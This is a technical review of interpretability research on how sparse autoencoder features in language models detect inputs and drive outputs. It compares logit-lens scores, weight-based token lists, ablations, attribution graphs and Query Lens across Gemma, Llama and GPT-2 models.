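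DAFI tests a description of a feature's inputs by having a language model write some prompts that fit it and others that narrowly miss. If the description is good, the fitting prompts activate the feature and the near misses do not. Across 250 features from five layers, the combined success rate was above 90% in each layer. In layer 24 of 26, 94% of the fitting prompts activated the feature and 94% of the near misses left it inactive. The agent had up to ten rounds to improve its descriptions against this same test, which inflates these figures, but its first drafts for layer 24 had already reached 86% and 74%. Late features evidently detect things that people can describe, so their near-zero input scores do not show that they are poor detectors.

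Liu and colleagues then compared the two descriptions for the 215 features where both had passed. The descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of these features, different but related concepts (such as tourism and Malibu) for 63.7%, and concepts with no clear connection for the remaining 7%. These groupings are rough, since two human raters chose the same label for only 70% of a sample of 40 features. Still, if the descriptions differ this often, a single list of tokens is unlikely to describe both what a feature detects and what it promotes.

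In the early layers the problem is reversed. Liu and colleagues observe that the logit-lens list there often just repeats the tokens that activate the feature, and Gemma-2's tied embeddings make this more likely. This repetition gives early features high input scores but makes their lists a poor guide to their effects.

Arad and colleagues answer the objection that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers by noting that the coherent lists they found in layers 0 and 1 come with high input scores. For instance, one feature in layer 1 fires on the symbol Δ and has "deltas", "Delta" and "DeltaTime" on its list. This answers the objection for the input score, which depends only on whether the list matches what the feature detects. The output score depends on whether the list predicts what the feature does after many further layers, and a list that matches the input may not predict this. If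 the prediction is wrong, an early feature will have an output score near zero however much it changes the output.

### One prompt, one token and a large push

The output score is computed from the model's output after three words and a comma. If a feature makes later layers copy a name from earlier in the text, there would be no name to copy. A feature that affects the end of a sentence might do little at the start. The score also ignores every token outside the list of 20 and all but one of the tokens on it.

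The amplification used for scoring is also stronger than fluent steering usually requires. In Arad and colleagues' examples, the best strength was 4 for a feature that promotes "profile" and 1.6 for one that promotes "crime", compared with 10 for scoring. Paulo and colleagues had warned that a strong enough intervention is trivial to interpret, because it can force the same output whatever the prompt. They recommend comparing features at equal strength, measured by how far the intervention moves the model's predictions on average (the KL divergence from its normal output). Arad and colleagues instead keep the multiplier fixed, so the intervention may change the predictions much more in one layer than in another.

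In the last layer, a large push also makes the result partly automatic. The normalisation before the unembedding removes the length of a vector and keeps its direction. As the size $c$ of the push grows, the original stream $x$ matters less and less:

$$W_U^\top\, \text{LN}(x + c\, d_i) \;\longrightarrow\; W_U^\top\, \text{LN}(d_i)$$

The right-hand side is the logit lens applied to the feature, the same calculation that produced the token list. After the last layer, no further layers can alter the push, so a strong enough push must bring the listed tokens to the top, even if the feature is replaced by a random direction with its own list. The score then depends mainly on how sharply the lens favours a single token. A push at an earlier layer passes through more layers that can change its effect. Output scores could therefore rise with depth even if features in every layer were equally important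 to the output.

### Low scores do not mean that a feature is idle

A low output score means one strong push, on one prompt, made none of the listed tokens likely. Liu and Deng used a gentler test on Gemma-2-9B. They took features with coherent token lists, found the text that activated each one most strongly, and set the feature to zero there. In layers 5 to 20, where output scores are mostly near zero, this changed the logit of the feature's top listed token by a median of 0.8 to 1.4, depending on the layer. Removing a comparison feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length changed that logit by only 0.02 to 0.04.

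A rise of 1.2 in a logit multiplies a token's odds by about 3.3. This can matter when the token is already a plausible next word, but if its probability is one in 100,000, the rise has almost no effect on a score based on probability. The result is also limited as evidence that these features drive the output, because Liu and Deng chose features whose lists were coherent. They also report the size of the change without its direction, so some of these features may have been making their top token less likely.

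DAFI also found recognisable effects in the middle layers. It amplifies features in text that already activates them and examines the tokens whose logits change most, rather than a fixed list. It then measures how much of the total increase in logits its description covers, and deducts for tokens the description wrongly includes. After revision, the average score was 0.68 in layer 0, 0.66 in layer 12 and 0.70 in layer 24. Because the measure is relative, a tiny effect with a clear pattern can score as high as a large one. The scores therefore show that middle-layer features have describable effects, but not how strong those effects are.

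The attention-redirecting features that Liu and Deng studied could also have low scores on both measures while being important to the computation.

### How much of the split is due to depth

Arad and colleagues plot features from all layers together, so the clustering near the axes could come entirely from the difference between early and late layers. Even within one layer, a shortage of hybrids would not show that detecting and driving exclude each other, because high output scores are uncommon. About 60% of all the features have output scores below 0.01. Suppose that 70% of a layer's features had high input scores and 5% had high output scores, with no relation between the two. Chance alone would then make 3.5% of the features hybrids. A layer with clearly fewer hybrids than its own base rates predict would be evidence for specialisation, but Arad and colleagues do not report that comparison.

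There is better evidence that the output score reflects more than depth. When Arad and colleagues looked only at later layers, features with higher output scores still steered better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, kept depth constant by training SAEs on a single layer of each of three models. Selecting features by output score improved steering in all three. Liu and colleagues found no such benefit in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using a different test procedure from the original study. On balance, features in the same layer seem to differ in how well they drive the output, and the score reflects some of that difference.

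The shared token list may not be the best way to find them, though. Wang and colleagues also tried a measure that uses no list and records only how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Selecting features by this measure gave better steering than selecting them by output score in all three models.

These steering results do not show whether good drivers are worse detectors. The closest evidence comes from another comparison by Wang and colleagues, who trained 30 SAEs on the chosen layer of each model. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could predict when features would fire from written descriptions of them, and how well the features steered. SAEs that did better on the first measure tended to do slightly better on the second, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relation) between 0.22 and 0.46 in the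 three models. A trade-off would suggest negative correlations, but this comparison is between whole SAEs, so the features that are easiest to predict within each SAE could still be the weakest at steering.

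## What the weights show

Arad and colleagues' scores depend on the choice of prompt, steering strength and sample sentences. Researchers can avoid these choices by working from the weights alone. A feature's directions and the model's embedding matrices don't change from text to text, so multiplying them gives the tokens that each direction lines up with, for every feature, without running the model. This also produces a separate list of tokens for the encoder direction, whereas the input score uses the decoder's list.

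### Prediction and suppression neurons

The approach began with neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens, but looked at the scores of the whole vocabulary instead of just the top few tokens. If a vector is unrelated to any particular tokens, the scores form roughly a bell curve. *Prediction neurons* depart from this curve by raising the scores of a small, related set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. *Suppression neurons* lower the scores of such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening bracket. *Partition neurons* split the vocabulary, for example by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

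Simple statistics identify these neurons automatically. Kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values, is 3 for a bell curve. If 50 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens score ten standard deviations above the others, the kurtosis rises to about 11. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis but differ in skew. Partition neurons have high variance.

Gurnee and colleagues applied this analysis to five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. In each, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. Because GPT-2 ties its embeddings, they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with untied embeddings and found largely the same pattern. The concentration of output-driving neurons in late layers is therefore not a by-product of tying.

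Suppression neurons also show that a label based on activating text can be badly misleading. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Someone who read only the passages that most activate a year-suppressing neuron would see that a year usually comes next and might conclude that the neuron predicts years. The researchers think such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain and keep the model from being overconfident.

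Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, counted the same neuron types in 11 models from three families. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle layer, and their number peaked about 85% of the way through the model. The researchers also applied the logit lens to the residual stream after each layer. The results moved little towards the final prediction in the first half of the model, then approached it steadily as prediction neurons became more common. When the researchers deleted one layer at a time, removing the first was catastrophic, but removing a middle layer usually did little harm.

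Lad and colleagues proposed four stages based on this. The model first joins word fragments into whole words and names, then builds up features of the context, then turns these into candidate next tokens, and finally removes what the prediction does not need. They call the boundaries between stages fuzzy and the framework tentative. If the framework is roughly right, much of the division between input and output features could simply be a division between stages.

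However, the shape of the logit distribution leaves most neurons unsorted. Microsoft's Phi models had the highest share of sorted neurons, with nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer. GPT-2's shares were between an eighth and a fifth as large.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Another way to sort neurons is to compare their reading and writing vectors with each other, without using tokens at all. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, did this for 12 models. Most recent models use *gated* neurons, which read the stream with two vectors and add

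$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

The Swish function stays near zero for negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The gate vector therefore largely determines whether the neuron is active, and the input vector sets the size and sign of what the neuron adds. Gerstner and Schütze sorted neurons into six classes by the cosines between these vectors, counting two vectors as aligned if their cosine was above 0.5 or below -0.5.

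| | Output aligned with the gate vector | Output not aligned with the gate vector |
|---|---|---|
| Output points the same way as the input vector | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Output points the opposite way | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Output not aligned with the input vector | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens what it detects, and a depletion neuron weakens it. One enrichment neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B fires when "review" is already a likely next word, for instance after the description of an e-book, and makes it even more likely. The conditional versions of both types do the same only when the gate vector detects something else in the residual stream, such as a sign that a verb should come next.

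In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction that they also read, and the share rises to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the typical neuron tends towards enrichment in the early-middle layers and towards depletion in the last few. The comparison does not use the input or output embedding matrix, and the trend appears with both tied embeddings (Gemma-2) and untied embeddings (Llama-3.1-8B).

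These results fit poorly with a division into detectors and drivers. The "review" neuron detects that a word is coming and promotes the same word, so it does both jobs. The six classes also don't correspond to six separate groups. Most neurons in a layer form one broad cloud, and the 0.5 cutoff runs through it. The cloud is on the enrichment side for much of the model and moves to the other side near the end. Perfect alignment is rare, which suggests that most enrichment neurons add something related to what they detect rather than an exact copy. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of detecting "Ireland" and adding "Dublin".

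Gerstner and Schütze chose case studies that were easy to interpret, all from the last layers, and left ablation experiments to later work. Their neuron classes still matter for newer models, because Arora and colleagues explained subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B with only about 200 MLP neurons. The method does not work on SAEs, though, because reconstruction training pulls each feature's encoder and decoder directions together regardless of how the model uses the information.

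### Two token lists for every SAE feature

Liu and Deng instead compare each side of an SAE feature with the model's vocabulary. With $e_i$ for the encoder direction, they compute

$$\ell_E = W_E\, e_i, \qquad \ell_U = W_U^\top\, \text{LN}(d_i)$$

Each gives one score per token. Tokens with high scores in $\ell_E$ have embeddings that should switch the feature on, so they form a *recognition list*. The feature directly promotes tokens with high scores in $\ell_U$. These form a *prediction list*, which is the output of the ordinary logit lens.

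Any vector produces a list, so Liu and Deng needed a way to tell meaningful lists from random ones. They use three tests:

- **Spelling.** The top ten tokens should be similar as strings. "http" and "https" differ by one letter out of five, which gives a similarity of 0.8.
- **Embedding similarity.** The model's own vectors for the top ten tokens should point in similar directions.
- **Concentration.** After a softmax over the top 100 scores, a few tokens should dominate. The measure is entropy, which is 0 if one token takes everything and $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$ if all are equal.

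A feature counts as coherent on one side if that side's list passes all three tests. In layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, one coherent feature's list includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another's includes "your" in several languages. The spelling test favours variants of a single word, so a feature that promotes a broad category, such as country names, could easily fail.

The results differ sharply between the two model families. The table gives the share of coherent features for the larger Gemma-2 model and for Llama-3.1-8B.

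| Model and list | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, recognition | high | low | high | 25.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, prediction | high | low | high | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recognition | very high | negligible | negligible | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prediction | near zero | rising | over 50% at the end | 20.8% |

In Gemma, the share of features with coherent lists follows the same U-shape across layers for both recognition and prediction, and the smaller Gemma-2 model shows the same pattern. The two kinds of list differ in Llama, where early features have coherent recognition lists but incoherent prediction lists, and late features have the reverse. The two shares cross at layer 11 of 32, where fewer than 1% of features have a coherent list of either kind.

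The Llama results thus provide clear evidence that the vocabulary-related role of features changes with depth. They provide little evidence of two kinds of feature within a layer, because no layer has substantial shares of both features coherent only on one side and features coherent only on the other.

### How much the pass rates mean

On average, about 25% of the features in Gemma are classified, but that figure depends heavily on the cutoffs and doesn't estimate how many features have a role in predicting tokens. Each cutoff is a reference layer's median, so half of that layer's features pass each test by construction. If the tests were unrelated, 12.5% would pass all three. But the tests are correlated, with average rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 in Gemma-2-9B. With correlations of that size and roughly bell-shaped scores, about 26–31% of the reference layer's features would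 pass all three tests, whatever those features were like.

Moving the cutoffs confirms this. About 50% of Gemma-2-9B's features have coherent prediction lists when each cutoff is at the 25th percentile, but only 10% do at the 75th. The ranking of layers by their share of coherent prediction lists is much more stable. Across that range of cutoffs, its correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.95 in all three models. For recognition lists, the lowest correlation was 0.72.

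The concentration test is also harder to interpret for recognition lists. Their entropy cutoffs lie between 4.598 and 4.605, almost at the maximum, so even the lists that pass are nearly flat. Liu and Deng don't normalise the encoder direction, and a longer vector lowers the entropy without changing the order of the tokens. Some of the variation between layers may therefore come from the length of the encoder directions.

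As an independent check on coherence, Liu and Deng showed Llama-3-70B-Instruct the top five tokens of each of thousands of features and asked whether the five tokens shared one meaning. Its answers agreed well with the tests (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.80 and 0.87 for each combination of model and list). But the sample contained only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, and agreement would probably be lower on borderline features.

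Features in later layers may still detect things, even though few of them have coherent recognition lists. A recognition list comes from comparing the encoder with the embeddings of single tokens, and the stream soon holds much more than those. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces how Llama2-7B assembles English words that its vocabulary splits into pieces. Attention in layer 1 carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and that layer's MLP combines them. A feature that detects the assembled word may not closely match the embedding of any of the word's pieces. DAFI's success in describing the inputs of late Gemma features also suggests that they still detect things.

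### Why tying makes detectors look like predictors

In a tied model $W_U^\top = W_E$, so both lists compare a direction with the same set of token vectors. They can differ only as far as the encoder and decoder directions differ (apart from the normalisation). With a cosine of 0.8, the average in Gemma-2-9B, and both directions scaled to length 1, the decoder direction is

$$d_i = 0.8\, e_i + 0.6\, u$$

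where $u$ is a direction perpendicular to $e_i$. Its scores are then

$$W_E\, d_i = 0.8\, W_E\, e_i + 0.6\, W_E\, u$$

The prediction list therefore contains a large copy of the recognition list, which would explain the "primary" feature's list.

An untied model has separate input and output vectors for "primary". In the untied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found only a moderate cosine of 0.574 between a token's input and output vectors, even after fitting the best linear map from one matrix to the other. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the lens to show "primary" for a feature that detects it. It might instead list words that often follow "primary", such as "school" and "care", which share neither spelling nor meaning and would fail the coherence tests. The encoder and decoder directions are also less alike in Llama's SAEs than in Gemma's, which makes the two lists differ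 even more.

The early layers of a tied model can produce a readable list without being closer to a prediction. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens on the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B and measured how far the lens's predictions were from the model's final output. At the input layer, the gap was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one, and it stayed larger in the tied model through the early layers. The two versions saw somewhat different training data, so tying may not explain the whole difference.

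This matters for Arad and colleagues' scores, which come only from Gemma-2. In Llama-3.1-8B, a perfect detector of "primary" could have an input score of zero, because its prediction list need not contain the word. So the high input scores in the first half of Gemma-2 may not reappear in untied models, which include most larger models, unless researchers take the list from the encoder side. The rise in output scores in late layers should carry over better, because late features have coherent prediction lists in both families and prediction neurons follow the same pattern in Pythia.

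Weight tying is a convincing explanation for the difference between Gemma and Llama, but one comparison can't establish it, because the SAEs also differ. They come from separate projects, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and Llama's have twice as many features per layer. A cleaner test would be to train SAEs with the same setup on tied and untied versions of one model, such as OLMo-1B.

### Testing the lists by ablation

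A list computed from weights is a prediction about what the model will do. Liu and Deng tested the decoder side of that prediction with ablations. The full experiment covered up to 100 coherent features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each coherent feature with a comparison feature that failed all three coherence tests.

In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the coherent feature changed the logit of its top listed token more than removing the comparison feature did. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits for coherent features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features. In Gemma, the effect was smallest in layer 20 and largest in layer 40, the deepest layer tested, where a feature has the most direct route to the output.

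This is good evidence that the lens can identify a token that a feature affects. It is weaker evidence that coherent features matter more than others, because the comparison favours them in two ways. First, the outcome is the logit of a token chosen from the coherent feature's own list, and there is no reason to expect the comparison feature to affect that token. Liu and Deng partly address this by also measuring the change in the whole output distribution, where coherent features again had much larger effects. This does not remove the second advantage, which comes from how the pairs were matched. Ablation removes $a_i d_i$, but the pairs were matched only on the length of $d_i$, not on the activation $a_i$. The coherent feature was at its peak on that text, while the comparison feature just happened to be active, so the comparison feature's contribution was probably smaller before ablation.

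The test also covers only layers 16 to 30 in Llama, where coherent prediction lists are already common, so it does not show how Llama's early detectors affect the output.

Ablation can't confirm the recognition lists either, because a feature with a completely wrong list could still have a large effect when ablated. Liu and Deng therefore treat the lists as predictions from the weights, with a language model's judgements as support. But the judge was given only the tokens, without any text on which the features fired, so it could confirm that a list made sense but not that the feature responds to those tokens. Testing the feature's response would require feeding the listed tokens to the model and checking whether the feature activates. Lee and colleagues' comparison of encoder-side lists with activating tokens in GPT-2 Small is a partial substitute.

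### What the logit lens cannot see

Even in the last layer, a unit can change the output without favouring any token. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the final layer of GPT-2 Medium that has one of the largest output vectors in the model but almost no effect through the lens. Its vector is nearly perpendicular to the unembedding directions, but it makes the stream longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else. If this halves the logits 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities of those three tokens go from 87%, 12% and 2% to 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the model becomes less certain. This doesn't show up through the lens because the lens normalises the neuron's vector separately from the rest of the stream.

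The lens misses much more in earlier layers, because it leaves out everything that later layers do with a feature. In their own attention experiments, for example, Liu and Deng found features that change which positions the next layer attends to, an effect that no list of tokens would reveal. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that zeroing neurons that recur across separately trained models changes the output. It concludes that those in early layers are especially important, although early neurons rarely look like prediction neurons through the lens.

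A single later neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose a feature writes a vector $d$ that the unembedding ignores, so that $W_U^\top d = 0$ and its prediction list is empty of meaning. A neuron in a later layer has key $k$ and value $v$, and $v$ promotes "school". When the feature is active at strength $a$, it changes the logits through that neuron by

$$\big[f\big((x + a\,d)\cdot k\big) - f(x \cdot k)\big]\; W_U^\top v$$

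where $x$ is the rest of the stream and $f$ sets negative values to zero. If $a\,d \cdot k = 3$ and $x \cdot k = 1$, the neuron's activation rises from 1 to 4 and "school" becomes more likely. The lens can also err in the other direction. If $v$ pointed along $-d$, as in a depletion neuron, the later layer would erase some of what the feature wrote, and a feature with a clear prediction list might have little effect on the output.

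Multiplying by the later layers' weights would include this neuron in the calculation, but it would not determine the size of the effect. If $x \cdot k$ were $-5$ instead of 1, the neuron would stay at zero with or without the feature, and "school" would gain nothing. The weights fix $d$, $k$ and $v$, but $x$ depends on the text, so measuring a feature's indirect effect requires running the model.

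## What attribution and intervention show

Ablation captures a feature's indirect effects, but it requires a separate run of the model for each feature, and even a short prompt can activate hundreds of features. Gradients estimate the effects of all these features at once.

### Activation times gradient

The estimate starts from a single number that summarises the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the difference in log probability between two verb forms:

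$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

The gradient of $m$ with respect to a feature's activation $a_i$ is the change in $m$ per unit of activation. Multiplying it by the activation gives the feature's estimated contribution:

$$C_i = a_i\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

If $m$ changed linearly with the feature's activation, ablating the feature would lower $m$ by exactly $C_i$. One forward pass and one backward pass give $C_i$ for every feature. To compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", researchers instead multiply the gradient by the difference between the feature's activations on the two prompts.

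A strongly active feature can contribute little to the model's output. A feature with an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.01 contributes 0.08, while one with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.9 contributes 0.9. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) therefore criticises many earlier SAE studies for using activations alone to interpret features or choose them for steering.

The same calculation also works backwards, from the feature to the text. If $x_p$ is the embedding of the token at position $p$, then

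$$x_p \cdot \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_p}$$

estimates how much that token contributes to the feature's activation. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) traces SAE features back to the input tokens in this way, first through the encoder and then through the model's earlier layers. Attribution can therefore measure a feature's role on both sides without using one token list for both. It can also credit context. If a feature fires on "Jordan" only after "Michael", the calculation should give both words some credit, although the strongest activation is always on "Jordan".

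### A feature with no direct effect

The earlier "school" example shows where the gradient estimate holds and where it fails. In that example, a feature has no direct effect but works through one later neuron. Suppose each unit of the feature's activation adds 1 to the neuron's input, and each unit of the neuron's activation adds 2 to the logit of "school". The feature's activation is 3, and the neuron sets negative input to zero. The feature's effect on "school" depends on what the rest of the residual stream adds to the neuron's input.

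| Input from the rest of the stream | Activation times gradient | Fall in the logit after ablation | Rise in the logit if the feature goes from 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| -2 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| -5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When the rest of the stream adds 1, the neuron is active with or without the feature, so the gradient predicts the effect of ablation exactly. When the rest adds -2, ablation lowers the neuron only from 1 to 0, and the gradient estimate is too large because the neuron can't fall below 0. When the rest adds -5, the neuron is off and the feature has no effect on this text, although strengthening the feature enough would switch the neuron on.

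*Integrated gradients* reduce the error by averaging the gradient over several activation values between zero and the actual value. In the -2 case, ten evenly spaced values are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The neuron is active at only three of them, so the average gradient is 0.6 and the estimate is 1.8, close to the true value of 2.

Marks and colleagues found that plain gradients accurately estimated the effects of SAE features in most of the network. In the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, plain gradients underestimated the true effects, and integrated gradients did much better. High input scores are common in Gemma-2's early layers, so plain gradients could make features there look even less able to drive the output than they are.

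### Circuits and attribution graphs

Attribution can also connect features to one another. Marks and colleagues treat each SAE feature as a node in the model's computation, along with the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They keep the nodes with large average contributions and then estimate the connections between them. In "The girls that the teacher sees", the next verb must agree with "girls", not the nearer "teacher". The circuits for this task in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B begin with features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, continue with features that mark where the clause ends, and end with features that favour one verb form.

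About 100 nodes accounted for most of the smaller model's performance on such tasks, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma's. Explaining half of the performance with neurons instead of features took around 1,500 neurons in the smaller model and 50,000 in Gemma. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors features, because each reconstruction error counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

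Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace the steps behind a single prediction and draw them as an *attribution graph*. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they then hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. This makes the influence of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

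$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, through the residual stream and the attention heads. If $a_s = 4$ and $w_{s \to t} = 0.5$, the source supplies 2 units of the target's input. The incoming edges together account for the target's whole input before its activation threshold, so they show what made it fire on this prompt. Its outgoing edges show what it then influenced.

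In one example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that the researchers label "say D", "say A" and "say G", each of which promotes the right letter in the right place. These feed into a "say DAG" feature, which raises the logit of the answer. Judged by the text that activates it, an "Analytics" feature is only an input feature, but it also helps cause the output, mostly through the "say" features in layer 13 and beyond.

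Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for a word inhibited the matching letter features, and a "say DA" group responded to changes in both "Digital" and "Analytics". Reversing a feature's sign is a stronger change than ablating it, so the test is better evidence that the connections exist than of their exact strengths. In a broader comparison, one feature's influence on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change, but the errors grew considerably over later layers.

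The graphs also show that it is easy to confuse the two roles when labelling a feature from text. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers and found a feature that detects pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9. They first thought it represented sums ending in 5, because such a sum usually came next in the passages that activated it. They discovered what it detected only by looking at its activity across all the two-digit problems.

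Even a "say X" feature depends on more than the word it promotes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features in larger transcoders were even more specific. Each feature seems to promote "during" only in some contexts, so its label leaves out part of what it detects.

### What frozen attention hides

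Attribution graphs show what information an attention head moves, but not why the head attended to the position that information came from. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns, which their method holds fixed.

For some prompts, this leaves out the main step. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that name. A feature that directs attention to the right name could be essential to the answer, but the graph would have no edge for that effect.

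Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. An attention head's score for two positions depends on the residual stream at both. Writing each stream as a sum of SAE features splits the score into a contribution from every pair of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

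Here $a_i$ is an activation at the attending position, $a'_j$ is one at the position it may attend to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. In the "Sally" example, a feature for the names of aunts and uncles was active on the earlier "Sally" and helped attract attention to it. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the attention calculation alone, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names.

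The method explains individual attention scores better than complete attention patterns, because a position with a high score can still receive little attention if another position scores higher. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) says the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

### Query Lens

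Graphs cover one prompt at a time, which makes it hard to compare large numbers of features. In *Query Lens*, Lee and colleagues keep the short token lists of the logit lens but include the indirect effects. The value variant scores the tokens that a feature in layer $l$ promotes, using the earlier formula for its effect through all later layers:

$$s_{\text{value}} = W_U^\top \left[\,\prod_{k>l} (I + J_M^k)(I + J_A^k)\right] d_i$$

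As before, the $J$ matrices describe how the later attention and MLP parts respond to a small change. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so a feature in layer 6 has twelve such parts after it and $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ routes to the output. The logit lens keeps only the direct route.

A single calculation can sum all the routes without computing each one separately. It starts with $u = d_i$ and replaces $u$ with $u + Ju$ at each attention or MLP part. After the last layer, $u$ contains the sum. This takes about as much compute as one ordinary pass through those layers.

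The key variant works backwards from the encoder direction $e_i$. If $w_x$ is the embedding of the current token and $w_t$ that of a possible replacement, the score of the replacement is

$$s_{\text{key}}(t) = e_i^\top \left[\,\prod_{k \le l} (I + J_M^k)(I + J_A^k)\right] \frac{w_t - w_x}{\lVert w_t - w_x \rVert}$$

A high score means that a small step from the current token's embedding towards the replacement's would increase the feature's value before the SAE applies its threshold. Lee and colleagues use this value because an inactive feature's gradient is zero after the threshold, so it can't be used to find what would activate the feature.

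Both variants need sample text because the $J$ matrices depend on it. Lee and colleagues used about 33,000 tokens. When they repeated the calculation on GPT-2 Small with three different samples, the tokens common to all three lists made up, on average, more than 83% of the tokens that appeared in any of them. The lists therefore depend little on the choice of sample, though they may still average over effects that differ from text to text.

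Lee and colleagues tested the top 25 tokens on each list. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they steered the feature after 100 neutral openings, found the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most, and calculated the share of those that are on the list. They chose steering strengths that shifted the model's predictions by the same amount for every feature. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Small.

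| Source of the token list | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on the encoder | 7.84% | 4.32% |
| Logit lens on the decoder | 11.74% | 12.57% |
| Tuned lens on the decoder | 8.24% | 12.03% |
| Ablation | 6.63% | 5.69% |
| Clamping the feature (best setting for each score) | 31.47% | 13.61% |
| Query Lens, key variant | 39.32% | 1.97% |
| Query Lens, value variant | 26.43% | 15.24% |

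Including indirect effects raises the encoder's input score from 7.84% to 39.32%, but it raises the decoder's output score only from 12.57% to 15.24%. The tuned lens does no better than the logit lens here. Lee and colleagues think this is because the tuned lens was trained on whole residual streams, which look very different from a single feature's direction.

Even the best output scores are low. A score of 15.24% means the list contains fewer than four of the 25 tokens that steering promotes most. That is far better than the 0.05% expected by chance, but someone who relied on the list would miss most of the effect. In Gemma-3-4B, a newer and larger model, the best output score was 6.99% with an SAE of about 16,000 features and 3.53%, or less than one token in 25, with an SAE of about 65,000.

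These scores share their names with Arad and colleagues' scores but measure different things. Arad and colleagues' output score measures how strongly a feature can promote a token from its own list, whereas Lee and colleagues' measures how well a list predicts what the feature promotes. Even a powerful feature gets a zero output score from Lee and colleagues if its list is wrong, so the low percentages reflect the difficulty of prediction more than a shortage of output features.

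The poor result for ablation also needs careful interpretation. The test favors clamping because it counts a list as correct if it matches the effects of amplification. Ablation measures a feature's contribution at its natural strength, and there are few places to measure this for features that rarely fire.

Query Lens can do worse than the logit lens in late layers. In layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B, Query Lens had an average output score of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for the logit lens. In layer 22, Query Lens scored 15.6% and the logit lens 18.3%. Lee and colleagues attribute the worse results in late layers to how indirect effects vary between texts. Near the output, these effects add little information but still add noise.

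Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small subspace. To test this, they fitted a simple linear map from feature directions in one layer of GPT-2 Small to the responses of each later layer. Maps to the same later layer shared much more structure than maps to different ones. But the overlap they report is between the spaces containing the responses, so it is more direct evidence about where layers write than about what they read.

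### "Can push" and "does push"

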